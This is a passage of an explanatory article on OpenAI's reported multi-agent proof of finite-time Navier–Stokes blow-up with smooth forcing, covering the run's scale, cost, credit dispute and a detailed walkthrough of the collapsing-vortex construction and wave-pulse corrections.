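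These dates are consistent if the agents started on Tuesday afternoon or evening and the Lean work followed directly. The proof would then have arrived between about 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on Saturday. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told a press briefing that the proof was developed over the weekend. On this timing, at most 16 of the search's 88 hours fell on the weekend, so his description fits the end of the search and the Lean work better than the whole search.

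### Messages, tokens and cost

OpenAI measured the agents' output in tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. A token averages about three quarters of an English word.

| | Messages | Output tokens | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 2.7 million | about 130 billion | about 48,000 |
| All other problems | 2.2 million | about 170 billion | about 77,000 |
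| Total | 4.9 million | about 300 billion | about 61,000 |

OpenAI published the message and token counts for Navier–Stokes and for the total, and the other figures are calculated from these. It did not say where it counted the Euler run. More than half of the tokens seem to have gone to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and Euler was the only one of these that OpenAI reported solving.

If 10,000 agents shared the Navier–Stokes work equally, each produced about 13 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, and sent 270 messages. If they also all ran for the full 88 hours, each averaged about 41 tokens a second and sent a message about every 20 minutes.

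The agents probably did not all run for that long. OpenAI reports "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents" in the successful group, and The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* gives "as many as 10,000". Both figures describe the group's size at one time, and the group very likely grew when OpenAI moved agents over from other problems. If nearly all the tokens came from the last 38 hours, each agent averaged about 95 tokens a second instead of 41. The 130 billion tokens may also include the work of other Navier–Stokes groups, such as those on A and B, in which case the successful group produced fewer. If new agents replaced ones that had stopped, more than 10,000 took part and each produced fewer tokens on average.

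The same uncertainty affects any comparison with the Euler run, which took about 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents for 50 hours). Ten thousand agents would have used 380,000 agent-hours in the last 38 hours and 880,000 over the full 88. The Navier–Stokes proof therefore took very roughly a hundred times as many agent-hours, even though many of the agents had the Euler proof to start from.

The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, an average of eight or nine every second. No agent could follow all of them and still do mathematics, so the system must have limited what each agent received, perhaps through subgroups or summaries. OpenAI has not described how it did this, or said whether the agents had different jobs, such as proposing arguments or looking for errors.

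OpenAI executives told reporters only that the run cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine an estimate of several million dollars. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, called the run a "very expensive process" in The New York Times, and said that the cost of running AI tends to fall as companies become more efficient.

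The headline of AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* (2026), an item from the AINews newsletter, gives a much higher figure of over $40 million, which did not come from OpenAI. Spread over 130 billion tokens, $40 million is about $300 per million tokens, whereas $5 million would be about $38. The gap may exist because the newsletter estimated what a customer would have paid, while OpenAI's staff were counting the company's own computing costs. Neither Axios nor Quanta Magazine reports whether OpenAI's figure covers all the problems or just Navier–Stokes, or whether it includes the Lean work. Even on the lowest estimate, the search cost more than the $1 million prize, which OpenAI says it does not intend to claim.

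### What people decided and what the agents did

Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came before it. The search itself raises a similar question, since Quanta Magazine describes the agents as "autonomous" but also as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are fair, because the people and the agents made different kinds of decisions.

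In OpenAI's account, people did the following:

- They chose the problems, including the easier ones.
- They decided which groups would try to prove smoothness and which would look for a breakdown.
- They saw that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes a good bet, moved agents to it and gave them the Euler proof.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later pooled the results with Codex.
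- They switched the agents to the newer model.

The agents found the Euler proof, the intermediate results and the Navier–Stokes argument. OpenAI mentions no mathematical idea that came from a person during the run, and says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results. But people needed mathematical judgement to see that Euler was a sensible problem to try before Navier–Stokes, and to recognise how much an Euler solution mattered.

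According to Buckmaster, Bubeck had told Alpöge that the result took "very little human input". On the calls of 6 September, OpenAI's side showed Buckmaster a prompt and said that the model had received only the problem statement. Buckmaster wrote that this "turned out not to be true". During the calls, Bubeck's colleagues sent in corrections over an internal chat. In the corrected version he describes, a whole team had worked on the problem and tried several approaches. The work had started on the unforced problem, and the team had first set the model easier problems, including Euler. The team had also used Codex to produce the prompt that Buckmaster saw, and had used "an insane amount of compute".

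OpenAI's announcement two days later matches much of this, including the easier problems, the Euler result, the large number of agents and the use of Codex in preparing prompts. Buckmaster mainly complains that the first description left so much of it out. Whether "very little human input" was a fair summary depends partly on what counts as input. OpenAI reports almost no mathematical ideas from people, but it does report several human decisions that changed the course of the search.

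It is less clear how the agents came to work on a forced flow. Buckmaster wrote that one does not reach this direction in a few days by giving a model the problem statement, because hardly anyone else was working on it. According to OpenAI, the agents did not have to choose it themselves, since some groups had Alternatives C and D in their prompts. Those prompts could have only quoted the alternatives, or they could also have suggested a method, such as the layers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says it offered to show Alpöge and Buckmaster all its prompts, but it did not print them in the announcement or say how many people worked on the run.

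### Safeguards

OpenAI says that throughout the run it kept the strict safeguards it applies to all evaluations of its frontier models, "including monitoring and isolation". The cached copy of the internet was probably part of the isolation, because an agent that can only read stored pages cannot post online, write to anyone outside or break into a website.

OpenAI has not said how it monitored the agents, whether the monitoring covered their private reasoning as well as their messages, whether it flagged anything, or what would have made the staff stop the run. Software must have done most of the monitoring, presumably with the help of other AI models, because someone reading one message a minute, day and night, would need more than nine years to get through 4.9 million messages.

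## The collapsing vortex at the centre of the proof

The agents' proof centres on a vortex that shrinks to a point while spinning faster and faster. A smooth force starts the vortex in a fluid at rest, and the vortex's speed becomes unbounded at time 1.

### The theorem

The main theorem of OpenAI's paper is that for every viscosity ν > 0 there are a force f, a velocity u and a pressure p with these properties:

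- The force is smooth at all times, including time 1 and later, and it is zero outside a bounded region of space and a bounded interval of time. In symbols, f ∈ C_c^∞(ℝ³ × (0, ∞)).
- The velocity and pressure are smooth for 0 ≤ t < 1, solve the Navier–Stokes equations with this force, and are zero outside a fixed bounded region.
- The fluid starts from rest, so u(x, 0) = 0.
- The kinetic energy, ½∫|u(x, t)|² dx, stays below a fixed bound for all t < 1.
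- The greatest speed anywhere in the fluid is unbounded as t approaches 1.

Because smooth solutions with bounded energy are unique, this gives Alternative C.

It is enough to prove this for ν = 1. If u(x, t) is a solution with viscosity 1, then √ν u(x/√ν, t) is a solution with viscosity ν, with the force rescaled to match. In a fluid 100 times as viscous, the vortex is ten times as wide and ten times as fast, has 100,000 times the energy, and blows up at the same moment. All the sizes below are for viscosity 1.

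The proof starts by choosing a flow that blows up and taking its residual as the force. The difficulty is choosing the flow so that this force stays smooth, which means every derivative of the force, in space and time, must converge as t approaches 1.

In the finished flow, the fluid stays at rest for more than half the time up to the blow-up. The force then creates the vortex, already spinning and contracting, and after that does very little near its centre. The force and all its derivatives are zero at the point and moment of the blow-up. The energy bound is easy to prove, because a force like this can add only a finite amount of energy.

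### How the core spins up

The vortex is easiest to describe using the distance r from a vertical axis and the height z above the point where the blow-up happens. Its velocity has a radial part (towards or away from the axis), a swirl (around it) and an axial part (along it). To leading order the vortex is axisymmetric, meaning that none of these parts depends on the angle around the axis.

In the core, the fluid spirals in towards the axis and leaves along it, upwards above a dividing layer near z = 0 and downwards below it. The fluid spins faster as it moves inward. Without viscosity, a parcel would keep its angular momentum per unit mass, which is r times its swirl speed, so halving its distance from the axis would double that speed. Viscosity counteracts this by carrying angular momentum back outwards. The balance between inflow and viscous loss sets how fast the swirl in the core grows.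 Pressure falls towards the axis, which keeps the fluid on its curved path.

The axial outflow keeps the process going, because an incompressible fluid cannot pile up near the axis. To leading order, the net flow through each horizontal plane is zero, so the fluid that leaves along the axis returns at a larger radius.

The core shrinks but the fluid is incompressible, so the fluid that makes up the core must change over time. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) calculated exact values for the flow at the core's centre. The axial velocity there increases with height at the rate 4/τ, where τ = 1 − t is the time left before the blow-up. Incompressibility then requires the fluid nearby to approach the axis at speed 2r/τ. The core's radius is proportional to τ^(1/2), so a point at a fixed fraction of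 that radius moves inward at r/(2τ). The fluid close to the axis therefore moves inward four times as fast as the core contracts.

### Size, speed and energy

OpenAI expresses the size and speed of the core as powers of τ. These powers involve a positive number h, which is less than 1/100 and fixed throughout the proof. The numerical columns below use h = 1/200 and omit constant factors.

| | Power of τ | τ = 10^(−6) | τ = 10^(−12) |
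|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Length | τ^(1/2−h) | 0.00107 | 0.00000115 |
| Swirl and axial speed | τ^(−1/2−h) | 1,070 | 1,150,000 |
| Volume | τ^(3/2−h) | 1.07 × 10^(−9) | 1.15 × 10^(−18) |
| Kinetic energy | τ^(1/2−3h) | 0.0012 | 0.0000015 |

The volume is the radius squared times the length, τ · τ^(1/2−h). The energy is the volume times the speed squared:

τ^(3/2−h) · τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h).

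The exponent is positive when h is below 1/6, so the energy of the core tends to zero even though its speed becomes infinite. The radius shrinks slightly faster than the length, so the core slowly becomes a more slender column. With h = 1/200, the ratio of length to radius is only 1.07 when a millionth of a unit of time is left.

The rate at which friction removes energy from the core also grows without limit. It is about τ^(−1/2−3h), or roughly 1,230 at τ = 10^(−6). At that rate the core's 0.0012 units of energy would be gone in about a millionth of a unit of time, which is all the time left, so the surrounding flow has to keep supplying more. The total loss is still finite, at about 0.0025 from τ = 10^(−6) to the blow-up.

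### Which effects balance

Radial transport, axial transport and radial friction all act at the same rate in the core, 1/τ. The radial speed is about τ^(−1/2), a little less than the swirl, and the core's radius is τ^(1/2), so fluid crosses the radius at a rate of τ^(−1/2)/τ^(1/2) = 1/τ. Dividing the axial speed by the core's length also gives 1/τ. Viscosity evens out differences over a distance ℓ at a rate of 1/ℓ², which is 1/τ when ℓ is the radius. None of these processes is negligible, so the core's equations have to include all three.

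Viscosity also acts along the axis, where distances are slightly longer and its effect is weaker. The axial rate is 1/length² = τ^(−1+2h), which is τ^(2h) times the radial rate. In the example, the axial rate is about 870,000 and the radial rate is a million, so axial diffusion doesn't look negligible. With h = 1/200, it falls to a tenth of radial diffusion only when τ reaches 10^(−100). However, the proof requires only that the ratio tend to zero. OpenAI first leaves axial diffusion out and then restores it through a series of corrections, each smaller than the last by a factor of τ^(2h).

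Rotation is the only process that outpaces the others. The Reynolds number, speed times distance divided by viscosity, measures how strongly motion dominates friction. For the swirl across the core's radius, it grows like τ^(−h), so the fluid makes more and more turns in the time viscosity takes to act across the core. For the inflow, it stays bounded, so friction never becomes negligible relative to the inward motion, even in the last moments.

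### Why the core is not symmetric

The core's lower half cannot mirror its upper half, although that would make the core simpler. The proof later adds small waves just outside the core, and these draw their energy from shear, the difference in velocity between neighbouring layers of fluid. The shear can come from swirl that falls off steeply with radius or from axial velocity that changes with radius.

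Away from the middle plane, the axial flow brings in angular momentum from layers that rotate faster, which keeps the fall in swirl steep. In a mirror-symmetric vortex, the axial velocity would be zero everywhere on the plane z = 0, so this supply would stop there, and there would be no axial shear to compensate. OpenAI therefore gives the core a slight upward bias, so that the layer where the rotational effect is weak no longer coincides with the layer where the axial shear vanishes.

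The bias is small. Close to the centre, the axial velocity on the axis is approximately

τ^(−1/2−h) · (4η + j), where η = z/τ^(1/2−h)

and j is a positive constant no greater than 1/20. The flow along the axis divides where 4η + j = 0, at most 1/80 of the core's length below the middle plane. In the example, the fluid at the centre moves upwards at no more than about 54, compared with a typical speed of 1,070.

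*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* identifies a second obstacle to a symmetric core. Certain integrals over each horizontal plane must be zero to keep the unwanted force from spreading outwards. One of them is the integral of the squared axial speed minus half the squared swirl speed. With mirror symmetry, the axial speed is zero on the middle plane but the swirl is not, so this integral would be negative there.

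### Faster than the self-similar rate

An exactly self-similar flow, in which all distances shrink like τ^(1/2), has a speed proportional to τ^(−1/2). Leray proved that in any unforced blow-up, the greatest speed stays above some constant times τ^(−1/2). A blow-up is "Type I" if the greatest speed also stays below some constant times τ^(−1/2), and "Type II" if it exceeds every such bound. The speed in the core is larger than the self-similar rate by a factor of τ^(−h), which grows without bound, so the blow-up is Type II. The blow-up in a later paper, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), is also Type II.

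The margin is small for any value of τ one might picture. In the example it is 7 per cent. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* gives a factor of only 1.4 at τ = 10^(−15), even with h close to its upper limit of 1/100. It also estimates that a real liquid would cavitate (form bubbles of vapour where the pressure is low), and a real gas would compress noticeably, before the factor reached 1.12.

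But the margin matters in theory, because earlier theorems rule out any slower blow-up for an axisymmetric flow without a force. If such a flow has no swirl, it stays smooth forever, which has been known since the late 1960s, as *Criticality of the Axially Symmetric Navier-Stokes Equations* (2015) recounts. For flows with swirl, Chen, Strain and colleagues excluded Type I blow-up in *Lower bounds on the blow-up rate of the axisymmetric Navier-Stokes equations II* (2007), showing that if the speed stays below C·τ^(−1/2), the flow is still smooth at τ = 0, no matter how large the constant C is. Gabriel Koch, Nikolai Nadirashvili, Seregin and Šverák reached similar results by another method, and excluded blow-up when the speed is at most C/r. Seregin and Šverák later excluded blow-up assuming the Type I bound only for the radial and axial parts of the velocity.

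These theorems do not strictly apply to the flow in the proof, which has a force and is not axisymmetric everywhere, but they show which designs were unlikely to work. Constantin and colleagues remark that decades of such results greatly help narrow the search for a flow that blows up.

The growth of the core also fits the theorem of Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák, which requires the integral of the cubed speed to be unbounded as a solution approaches blowup. Over the core this integral is about τ^(3/2−h) · τ^(−3/2−3h) = τ^(−4h). It grows without bound as τ approaches zero, though in the example it has reached only 1.3.

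### The outer flow

Well outside the core, the fluid only circles the axis, more slowly the farther out it is. The speed v(r, t) does not depend on height. Pressure supplies the inward pull that circular motion requires, and since nothing moves inwards or along the axis, the swirl changes only through viscosity:

∂v/∂t = ∂²v/∂r² + (1/r)∂v/∂r − v/r².

This is a form of the heat equation, and OpenAI uses an exact solution of it. The residual here is therefore zero, so this part of the flow needs no force.

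At the moment of blow-up, the outer swirl is proportional to r^(−1−2h). Putting r = τ^(1/2) into this formula gives τ^(−1/2−h), the typical speed in the core, so the two parts of the vortex have speeds of the same order where they meet. At any fixed distance from the axis, the outer velocity and pressure stay smooth through time 1, so fading the whole vortex out to zero farther away requires only a smooth force. The flow thus fits inside a bounded region without any walls.

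### Where the unwanted force comes from

The core satisfies the equations to leading order, and the outer flow satisfies them exactly. The two flows are joined in a ring-shaped region between them, the annulus, whose width is also about τ^(1/2). The terms of the equations do not cancel there, and they leave a residual of order τ^(−3/2−h), which is about a billion in the example and tends to infinity as τ tends to 0. If the proof stopped here, the vortex would need an infinite force in the annulus, which Alternative C does not allow.

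Joining the two flows in a better way would not avoid this as long as the flow is axisymmetric. In the vortex, r times the swirl speed, which is the angular momentum per unit mass, reaches about τ^(1/2) · τ^(−1/2−h) = τ^(−h), which grows without limit. But in an axisymmetric flow, pressure exerts no torque about the axis, transport only moves angular momentum from place to place, and friction cannot raise its peak value. Chen and colleagues rely on the resulting bound on r times the swirl speed in the unforced case. A smooth force could raise the peak, but only by a finite amount. An axisymmetric vortex with this growth therefore needs an infinite force somewhere.

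Constantin and colleagues proved a more general result. If an axisymmetric flow and its derivatives grow no faster than they do in this vortex, and the force and its first two spatial derivatives stay bounded, then the flow does not blow up. So the flow in the proof has to break the symmetry, and it does so in the annulus, while the core stays exactly axisymmetric.

They also concluded that the force in the proof cannot be exactly zero throughout any neighbourhood of the blow-up in the time leading up to it. Without a force, the velocity would be analytic in space, meaning that its values in one small ball determine it throughout the surrounding region. Since the flow is axisymmetric in the core, it would then be axisymmetric in the annulus too, and could not blow up. The force may still become extremely weak near the blow-up.

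The annulus is also hard to design because its parts depend on one another. The pressure on the axis depends on the swirl at every radius, so OpenAI cannot design the core separately. It first chooses an outer flow, which fixes the pressure on the axis, and then solves for the core as a power series outwards from the axis. To join the two without disturbing the outer flow, it has to match five integrals, which together determine the pressure, the radial velocity and the missing force farther out.

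The profile also meets a condition that makes the infinite force avoidable. At each height, the missing forces in the annulus produce, to leading order, no net torque and no net force along the axis. The annulus therefore needs no extra angular or axial momentum from outside, only a transfer of momentum from one radius to another, which short-lived pulses of small waves can carry out.

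## How the proof keeps the outside force smooth

OpenAI replaces the infinite force in the annulus with pulses of small waves, then makes the remaining force smooth with infinitely many corrections. The most delicate point is that these waves can carry momentum only in certain directions, so the vortex must be shaped so that it requires momentum to be carried only in those directions.

### The missing force as a flow of momentum

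Take a cylinder of radius r around the axis, and let R_θ be the part of the residual that pushes fluid around the axis. Per unit of height, it exerts a torque of 2π∫₀^r s²R_θ(s) ds on the fluid inside the cylinder. The fluid would gain the same angular momentum if that amount flowed in through the cylinder's side instead. OpenAI therefore defines a stress, an outward flow of momentum per unit area. One part is for momentum around the axis and the other is for momentum along it:

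T_θ(r) = −(1/r²) ∫₀^r s² R_θ(s) ds

T_z(r) = −(1/r) ∫₀^r s R_z(s) ds

Differentiating these formulas gives back the residual, as minus the divergence of the stress:

R_θ = −(∂/∂r + 2/r) T_θ and R_z = −(∂/∂r + 1/r) T_z.

The pair T = (T_θ, T_z) is zero in the core, because the residual is zero there to leading order. It is also zero beyond the annulus, because the missing forces have no net torque or axial force. Waves inside the annulus can therefore supply all of these forces. Pressure can balance the radial part of the residual, so that part needs no stress.

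The sizes below are powers of a quantity q. In the core, q is comparable to the time left, τ. Away from the middle plane, q also depends on height, and it tends to zero only when both τ and the height do. The annulus has a radius and width of about q^(1/2). Numerical examples again use h = 1/200 for convenience, although the construction of the outer flow requires h to be below e^(−10), about 0.000045.

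### How waves with zero average carry momentum

Suppose the fluid in half of a ring moves outwards at speed 2 and circles the axis faster than its surroundings by 3, while the fluid in the other half moves inwards at speed 2 and circles slower by 3. Both disturbances average to zero around the ring, but their product is 2 × 3 = 6 in one half and (−2) × (−3) = 6 in the other, so it averages to 6. There is a net outward flow of angular momentum because the fluid moving out carries more of it than the fluid moving in.

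For a smooth wave, the average product is half the product of the peaks, because cos² averages to 1/2. Axial momentum travels the same way, through the product of the radial and axial velocities.

Adding a wave w to the background flow u_B changes the residual exactly as follows (leaving the pressures out of the notation):

R(u_B + w) = R(u_B) + L(w) + ∇·(w ⊗ w).

The term L(w) contains the wave once. It covers the wave's own change in time, its transport and shearing by the background, its friction and its pressure. The last term contains the wave twice and is the divergence of the momentum flow that the wave carries. OpenAI chooses w so that L(w) is nearly zero, which means that the wave behaves almost as it would with no outside help. The wave also has to satisfy

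average of w_r w_θ = T_θ and average of w_r w_z = T_z.

The average of the last term then cancels R(u_B) to leading order. The waves also vary around the ring, which breaks the symmetry, as the proof requires.

The idea of supplying a stress with waves is older. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), an exposition of this half of the proof, traces it to work on weak solutions, including Buckmaster and Vicol's proof that these need not be unique. Lei and Ren explain that, unlike in that earlier work, the waves here must obey the linear dynamics of a fixed background, which restricts the stresses they can supply. The waves carry momentum for the collapsing vortex and then fade, unlike the ripples of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, each of which amplifies the next.

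### How a pulse grows and fades

Each wave forms a pulse that occupies a short range of radius, height and time but runs all the way around the axis, so a whole number of wavelengths has to fit around the ring. OpenAI writes each pulse as the curl of another field, which keeps the fluid incompressible because a curl always has zero divergence.

A very weak outside force starts the pulse, and the background flow then amplifies it. Fluid that circles slightly too fast is flung outwards. If the background's angular velocity falls steeply enough with radius, this fluid moves into slower fluid, so its excess speed increases and it is flung out harder. The disturbance grows exponentially, taking energy from the background flow.

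Without axial shear, this happens only where the angular momentum per unit mass decreases outwards. Near the outer edge of the annulus it decreases very slowly, no faster than r^(−2h). The formulas in OpenAI's paper give a growth rate there of at most 2√h times the angular velocity, or less than 1.4 per cent of it for the values of h that the proof allows. That rate is still enough because the vortex turns so fast near the blow-up.

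The shear that feeds the pulse also ends it. Fluid at different radii carries the wave crests along at different speeds, and this squeezes the crests together in the radial direction. Let s be the number of oscillations per unit length in the radial direction divided by the number along the surface of a cylinder. During a pulse's life, s triples. The growth rate falls in proportion to 1/√(1 + s²), while friction rises in proportion to 1 + s². The starting wavelength makes the two equal halfway through. If s is 1 at that point, and the unit is the growth rate of a wave with s = 0, the rates are:

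| | s | Growth | Friction | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.44 | +0.45 |
| Halfway | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| End | 1.5 | 0.55 | 1.15 | −0.59 |

The pulse therefore rises and falls roughly like a bell curve. Its duration, measured in turns of the vortex, is proportional to the square of log(1/q), so pulses nearer the blow-up last for more turns. At its start and end, the pulse is about q^(c·log(1/q)) times its peak size, where c is a positive constant. The exponent grows as q shrinks, so this factor eventually falls below any fixed power of q. Switching the pulse on and off at these times therefore requires a force that tends to zero at the blow-up, along with all its derivatives.

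### How large the pulses are

Two requirements determine a pulse's wavelength and amplitude, up to logarithmic factors. First, friction must damp the pulse at a rate comparable to its growth rate. The growth rate is about the background speed divided by the radius, which is q^(−1/2−h)/q^(1/2) = q^(−1−h). Friction acts on a wave of length ℓ at a rate of about 1/ℓ², so ℓ must be about q^(1/2+h/2). Second, the pulse must carry the stress T, whose size is q^(−1−h), so its amplitude must be about the square root of that, q^(−1/2−h/2).

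| | Power of q | q = 10^(−6) | q = 10^(−12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse amplitude | q^(−1/2−h/2) | 1,035 | 1,070,000 |
| Pulse wavelength | q^(1/2+h/2) | 0.00097 | 0.00000093 |
| Squared amplitude | q^(−1−h) | 1.07 × 10⁶ | 1.15 × 10¹² |
| Squared amplitude divided by radius | q^(−3/2−h) | 1.07 × 10⁹ | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is the force the pulses exert on the background. The divisor is the radius, not the much shorter wavelength the pulses eventually have, because the averaged momentum flow varies only across the width of the annulus. The result, q^(−3/2−h), is the size of the infinite force the pulses must replace.

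The waves become small only as q tends to zero. A pulse is weaker than the main vortex, and shorter than its radius, by a factor of q^(h/2). With h = 1/200, this factor is still 0.97 at q = 10^(−6) and reaches a tenth only at q = 10^(−400). With h below e^(−10), it does not reach a tenth until q is below 10^(−44,000). This does not affect the theorem, which is about the limit, but the values of q that the proof relies on are far too small for any simulation to reach.

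### Two families and a condition on signs

A pulse of amplitude a carries momentum in proportion to a², because the flow of momentum is a product of two velocities, each proportional to a. Since a² is never negative, no real value of a makes the pulse carry momentum backwards.

The stress has two components, so OpenAI uses two families of pulses whose crests lean in opposite directions. Let v₁ and v₂ be the momentum flows of the two families per unit of squared amplitude, each with a part around the axis and a part along it. The pulses can supply the stress if

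T = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂, with c₁ > 0 and c₂ > 0.

The amplitudes are then √c₁ and √c₂. For example, if v₁ = (1, 1) and v₂ = (1, −1), a stress of (3, 1) gives c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1. A stress of (1, 3) gives c₁ = 2 and c₂ = −1, which is impossible because a real wave's squared amplitude can't be negative.

To use this simple addition, the proof must also keep different pulses from interacting. OpenAI assigns pulses that share a region to separate slots in a fast timetable that depends on time and slightly on radius. No two of these pulses are ever at the same point at the same time, so the product of any two different pulses is zero.

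The directions of v₁ and v₂ are not free choices either. A pulse takes energy from the background only by carrying momentum against the shear, from faster fluid towards slower fluid. The two flows lie on either side of the direction exactly opposite to the shear, and they can spread only so far from it. Write Ω for the angular velocity of the background, and define

S_θ = r ∂Ω/∂r, S_z = ∂u_z/∂r and κ = (S_θ² + S_z²)/(Ω|S_θ|).

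Pulses can grow only if κ is greater than 2. Lei and Ren note that for a simple columnar vortex this is equivalent to a sufficient condition for instability found by Leibovich and Stewartson. When κ exceeds 2, some pair of families can supply T if the angle between T and the direction opposite to the shear is less than φ, where

tan φ = √(2/(κ − 2)).

This allows angles of up to 84 degrees at κ = 2.02, 45 degrees at κ = 4, and 27 degrees at κ = 10. Stronger shear makes the pulses grow faster but narrows the range of directions in which they can carry momentum.

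### Shaping the vortex to fit the condition

The condition must hold at every point of the annulus, with a margin that does not shrink as the blow-up approaches. OpenAI's initial vortex may fail this condition in part of the annulus, because κ may not exceed 2 there. Changing the vortex substantially would disturb the pressure and the radial flow elsewhere.

OpenAI solves this by adding a fine ripple to the background velocity in the radial direction. The function sin(1000x)/1000 never exceeds 0.001, but its slope swings between −1 and 1. Similarly, a ripple with a large frequency N changes the velocity by only about 1/N, but changes the shear by an amount that does not shrink with N. The shear moves repeatedly around a loop whose average is the old shear. This variation increases the average square of the shear, which raises κ above 2. OpenAI constructs the loop so that every point on it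 also satisfies the condition on T.

The ripple also disturbs the five integrals that allow the core and the outer flow to join, changing them by about 1/N. A small adjustment farther out restores them exactly. N is fixed, so the ripple keeps its shape as the vortex shrinks.

The stress fades to zero at the edges of the annulus, and the pulse amplitudes depend on its square root. The square root of a smooth function can have a corner where the function reaches zero, as √(x²) = |x| does. To avoid this, OpenAI makes the stress fade like e^(−c/y²), where y measures the distance to the edge on a logarithmic scale. The square root then fades like e^(−c/(2y²)), which is also smooth, so the pulse amplitudes are smooth too.

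The proof depends on the sign condition more than on any other step. If the condition failed anywhere in the annulus, these pulses could not cancel the leading part of the infinite force there, and the later corrections depend on that cancellation. Lei and Ren's later, shorter proof supports this judgement. They name two of OpenAI's ideas that they kept, the matching of the five integrals and the positive combination of two pulse flows, but they replaced the correction cycle described next.

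### The correction cycle

The first pulses cancel only the averaged, leading part of the infinite force, and the remainder is still infinite. It includes forces that oscillate around the ring and errors from confining the pulses to small regions. It also includes a mismatch in time, because the momentum flow at a given place is too large when a pulse peaks there and too small between pulses.

After some initial corrections to the mean flow, OpenAI repeats a cycle of four operations:

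1. Add new waves to cancel the part of the residual that oscillates around the ring. These waves start from zero, and the residual drives them.
2. Change the amplitudes of the original pulses slightly, to correct the averaged momentum flow.
3. Add a small velocity, the same all around the ring, whose rapid changes cancel the mismatch in time. Because the mismatch fluctuates so fast, the velocity needed is small.
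4. Solve five equations for integrals across the annulus. Two keep the corrections from adding net angular momentum or net axial flow. The other three remove errors that would otherwise prevent the pressure and the later corrections from fading to zero at the edges.

OpenAI recomputes the pressure and the full residual after each operation, so the input to each operation includes the errors the previous one created. Lei and Ren found that recomputing the pressure once per cycle is enough.

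Only the original pulses have to satisfy the sign condition, so operation 2 can make corrections even in a forbidden direction. Changing an amplitude from a to a + δ changes its square by 2aδ + δ². Since a is already positive, 2aδ can have either sign. For instance, with a = 10 and δ = −0.1, the square falls from 100 to 98.01. The intended change is −2, and the leftover 0.01 goes into the residual for the next cycle.

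Every cycle leaves new errors, but smaller ones. After j cycles, the averaged part of the residual is smaller than the original infinite force by a factor of about q^(hσ(j)), again ignoring logarithms, where

σ(j) = 1/5 + j/10.

The oscillating part improves at the same rate. Even the part of the residual that improves most slowly gains 0.17 per cycle in the estimates, but OpenAI uses the round figure of 0.1 for everything.

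With h = 1/200, each cycle gains 0.0005 in the power of q, so it takes 2,000 cycles to gain one full power. The original force is of size q^(−3/2−h), so the residual stays bounded only after about 3,000 cycles. With the much smaller h that the proof requires, one full power takes more than 220,000 cycles. A single induction argument covers all the cycles by showing that any flow meeting the conditions at stage j leads to one meeting the conditions at stage j + 1.

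Alternative C requires every derivative of the force to exist, so a bounded force is not enough. Each derivative makes the residual larger by some negative power of q. In the estimates, a derivative in space adds a factor of about q^(-1/2), which takes 1,000 more cycles to offset at h = 1/200, and a derivative in time adds a factor of about q^(-1), which takes 2,000 more. The proof depends on these factors not growing with the number of cycles, because otherwise more cycles might never offset them. With the factors fixed, for any derivative and any power of q, some finite number of cycles makes that derivative of the residual smaller than that power.

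The region where the estimates hold also must not shrink from cycle to cycle. Multiplying waves together creates new ones with two, three or more times as many crests around the ring. Friction is m² times as strong on a wave with m times as many crests, so the estimates for the original pulses also cover these new waves in the same region.

### Adding infinitely many corrections

No finite number of cycles controls all the derivatives, so the final flow must include infinitely many corrections. Their sum might diverge, because although each correction contains a higher power of q than the last, the constants in front may grow very fast. The series 1!·q + 2!·q² + 3!·q³ + … diverges for every positive q for this reason.

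To fix this, the proof includes each correction only close to the blow-up. In the example, this means including the term j!·q^j only where q is less than 1/(2j). The term is at most 1/2^j there, so the sum converges. Only finitely many terms appear at any given q, and more appear as q tends to zero. OpenAI multiplies correction j by a smooth cutoff that equals 1 near the blow-up and 0 beyond a distance that at least halves from one correction to the next. Before the blow-up, only finitely many corrections therefore apply at each point of the fluid, and their sum is smooth.

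The cutoffs change the residual, so OpenAI has to check that it still vanishes fast enough. For any power of q, OpenAI picks a finite stage at which the residual is already smaller than that power, and shows that all later corrections together change the residual by no more than that power. So near the blow-up, the residual of the full sum and all its derivatives are smaller than every power of q. OpenAI had already used the same technique to combine the smaller corrections to the axisymmetric vortex, such as those for axial friction.

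### Confining the flow and extending the force

The remaining steps use more standard tools. The flow so far exists only near the point and time of the blow-up, and it has to become one that starts from rest and stays in a bounded region. OpenAI writes the velocity as the curl of a vector potential plus a swirl around the axis, multiplies the potential and the swirl by a cutoff (a function that fades to zero), and then takes the curl of the potential. Both pieces then have zero divergence, whatever the cutoff, whereas multiplying the velocity itself by the cutoff would break incompressibility.

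Cutting off the flow creates extra forces only where the cutoff changes. Those places are away from the point and time of the blow-up, and the flow and all its derivatives stay bounded there up to time 1. Near the blow-up, the cutoff equals 1 and the flow is unchanged, so its speed still becomes unbounded.

The velocity in the construction stops at time 1, but Alternative C asks for a force that is smooth at all later times too. At each point x, let F_j(x) be the limit of the jth time derivative of the force as t approaches 1. OpenAI proves that all these limits exist and are smooth in x. A Taylor series in the time σ after the blow-up would then continue the force, except that it might not converge. Shrinking cutoffs solve this problem as well:

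f(x, 1 + σ) = Σ_j χ(b_jσ) (σ^j/j!) F_j(x),

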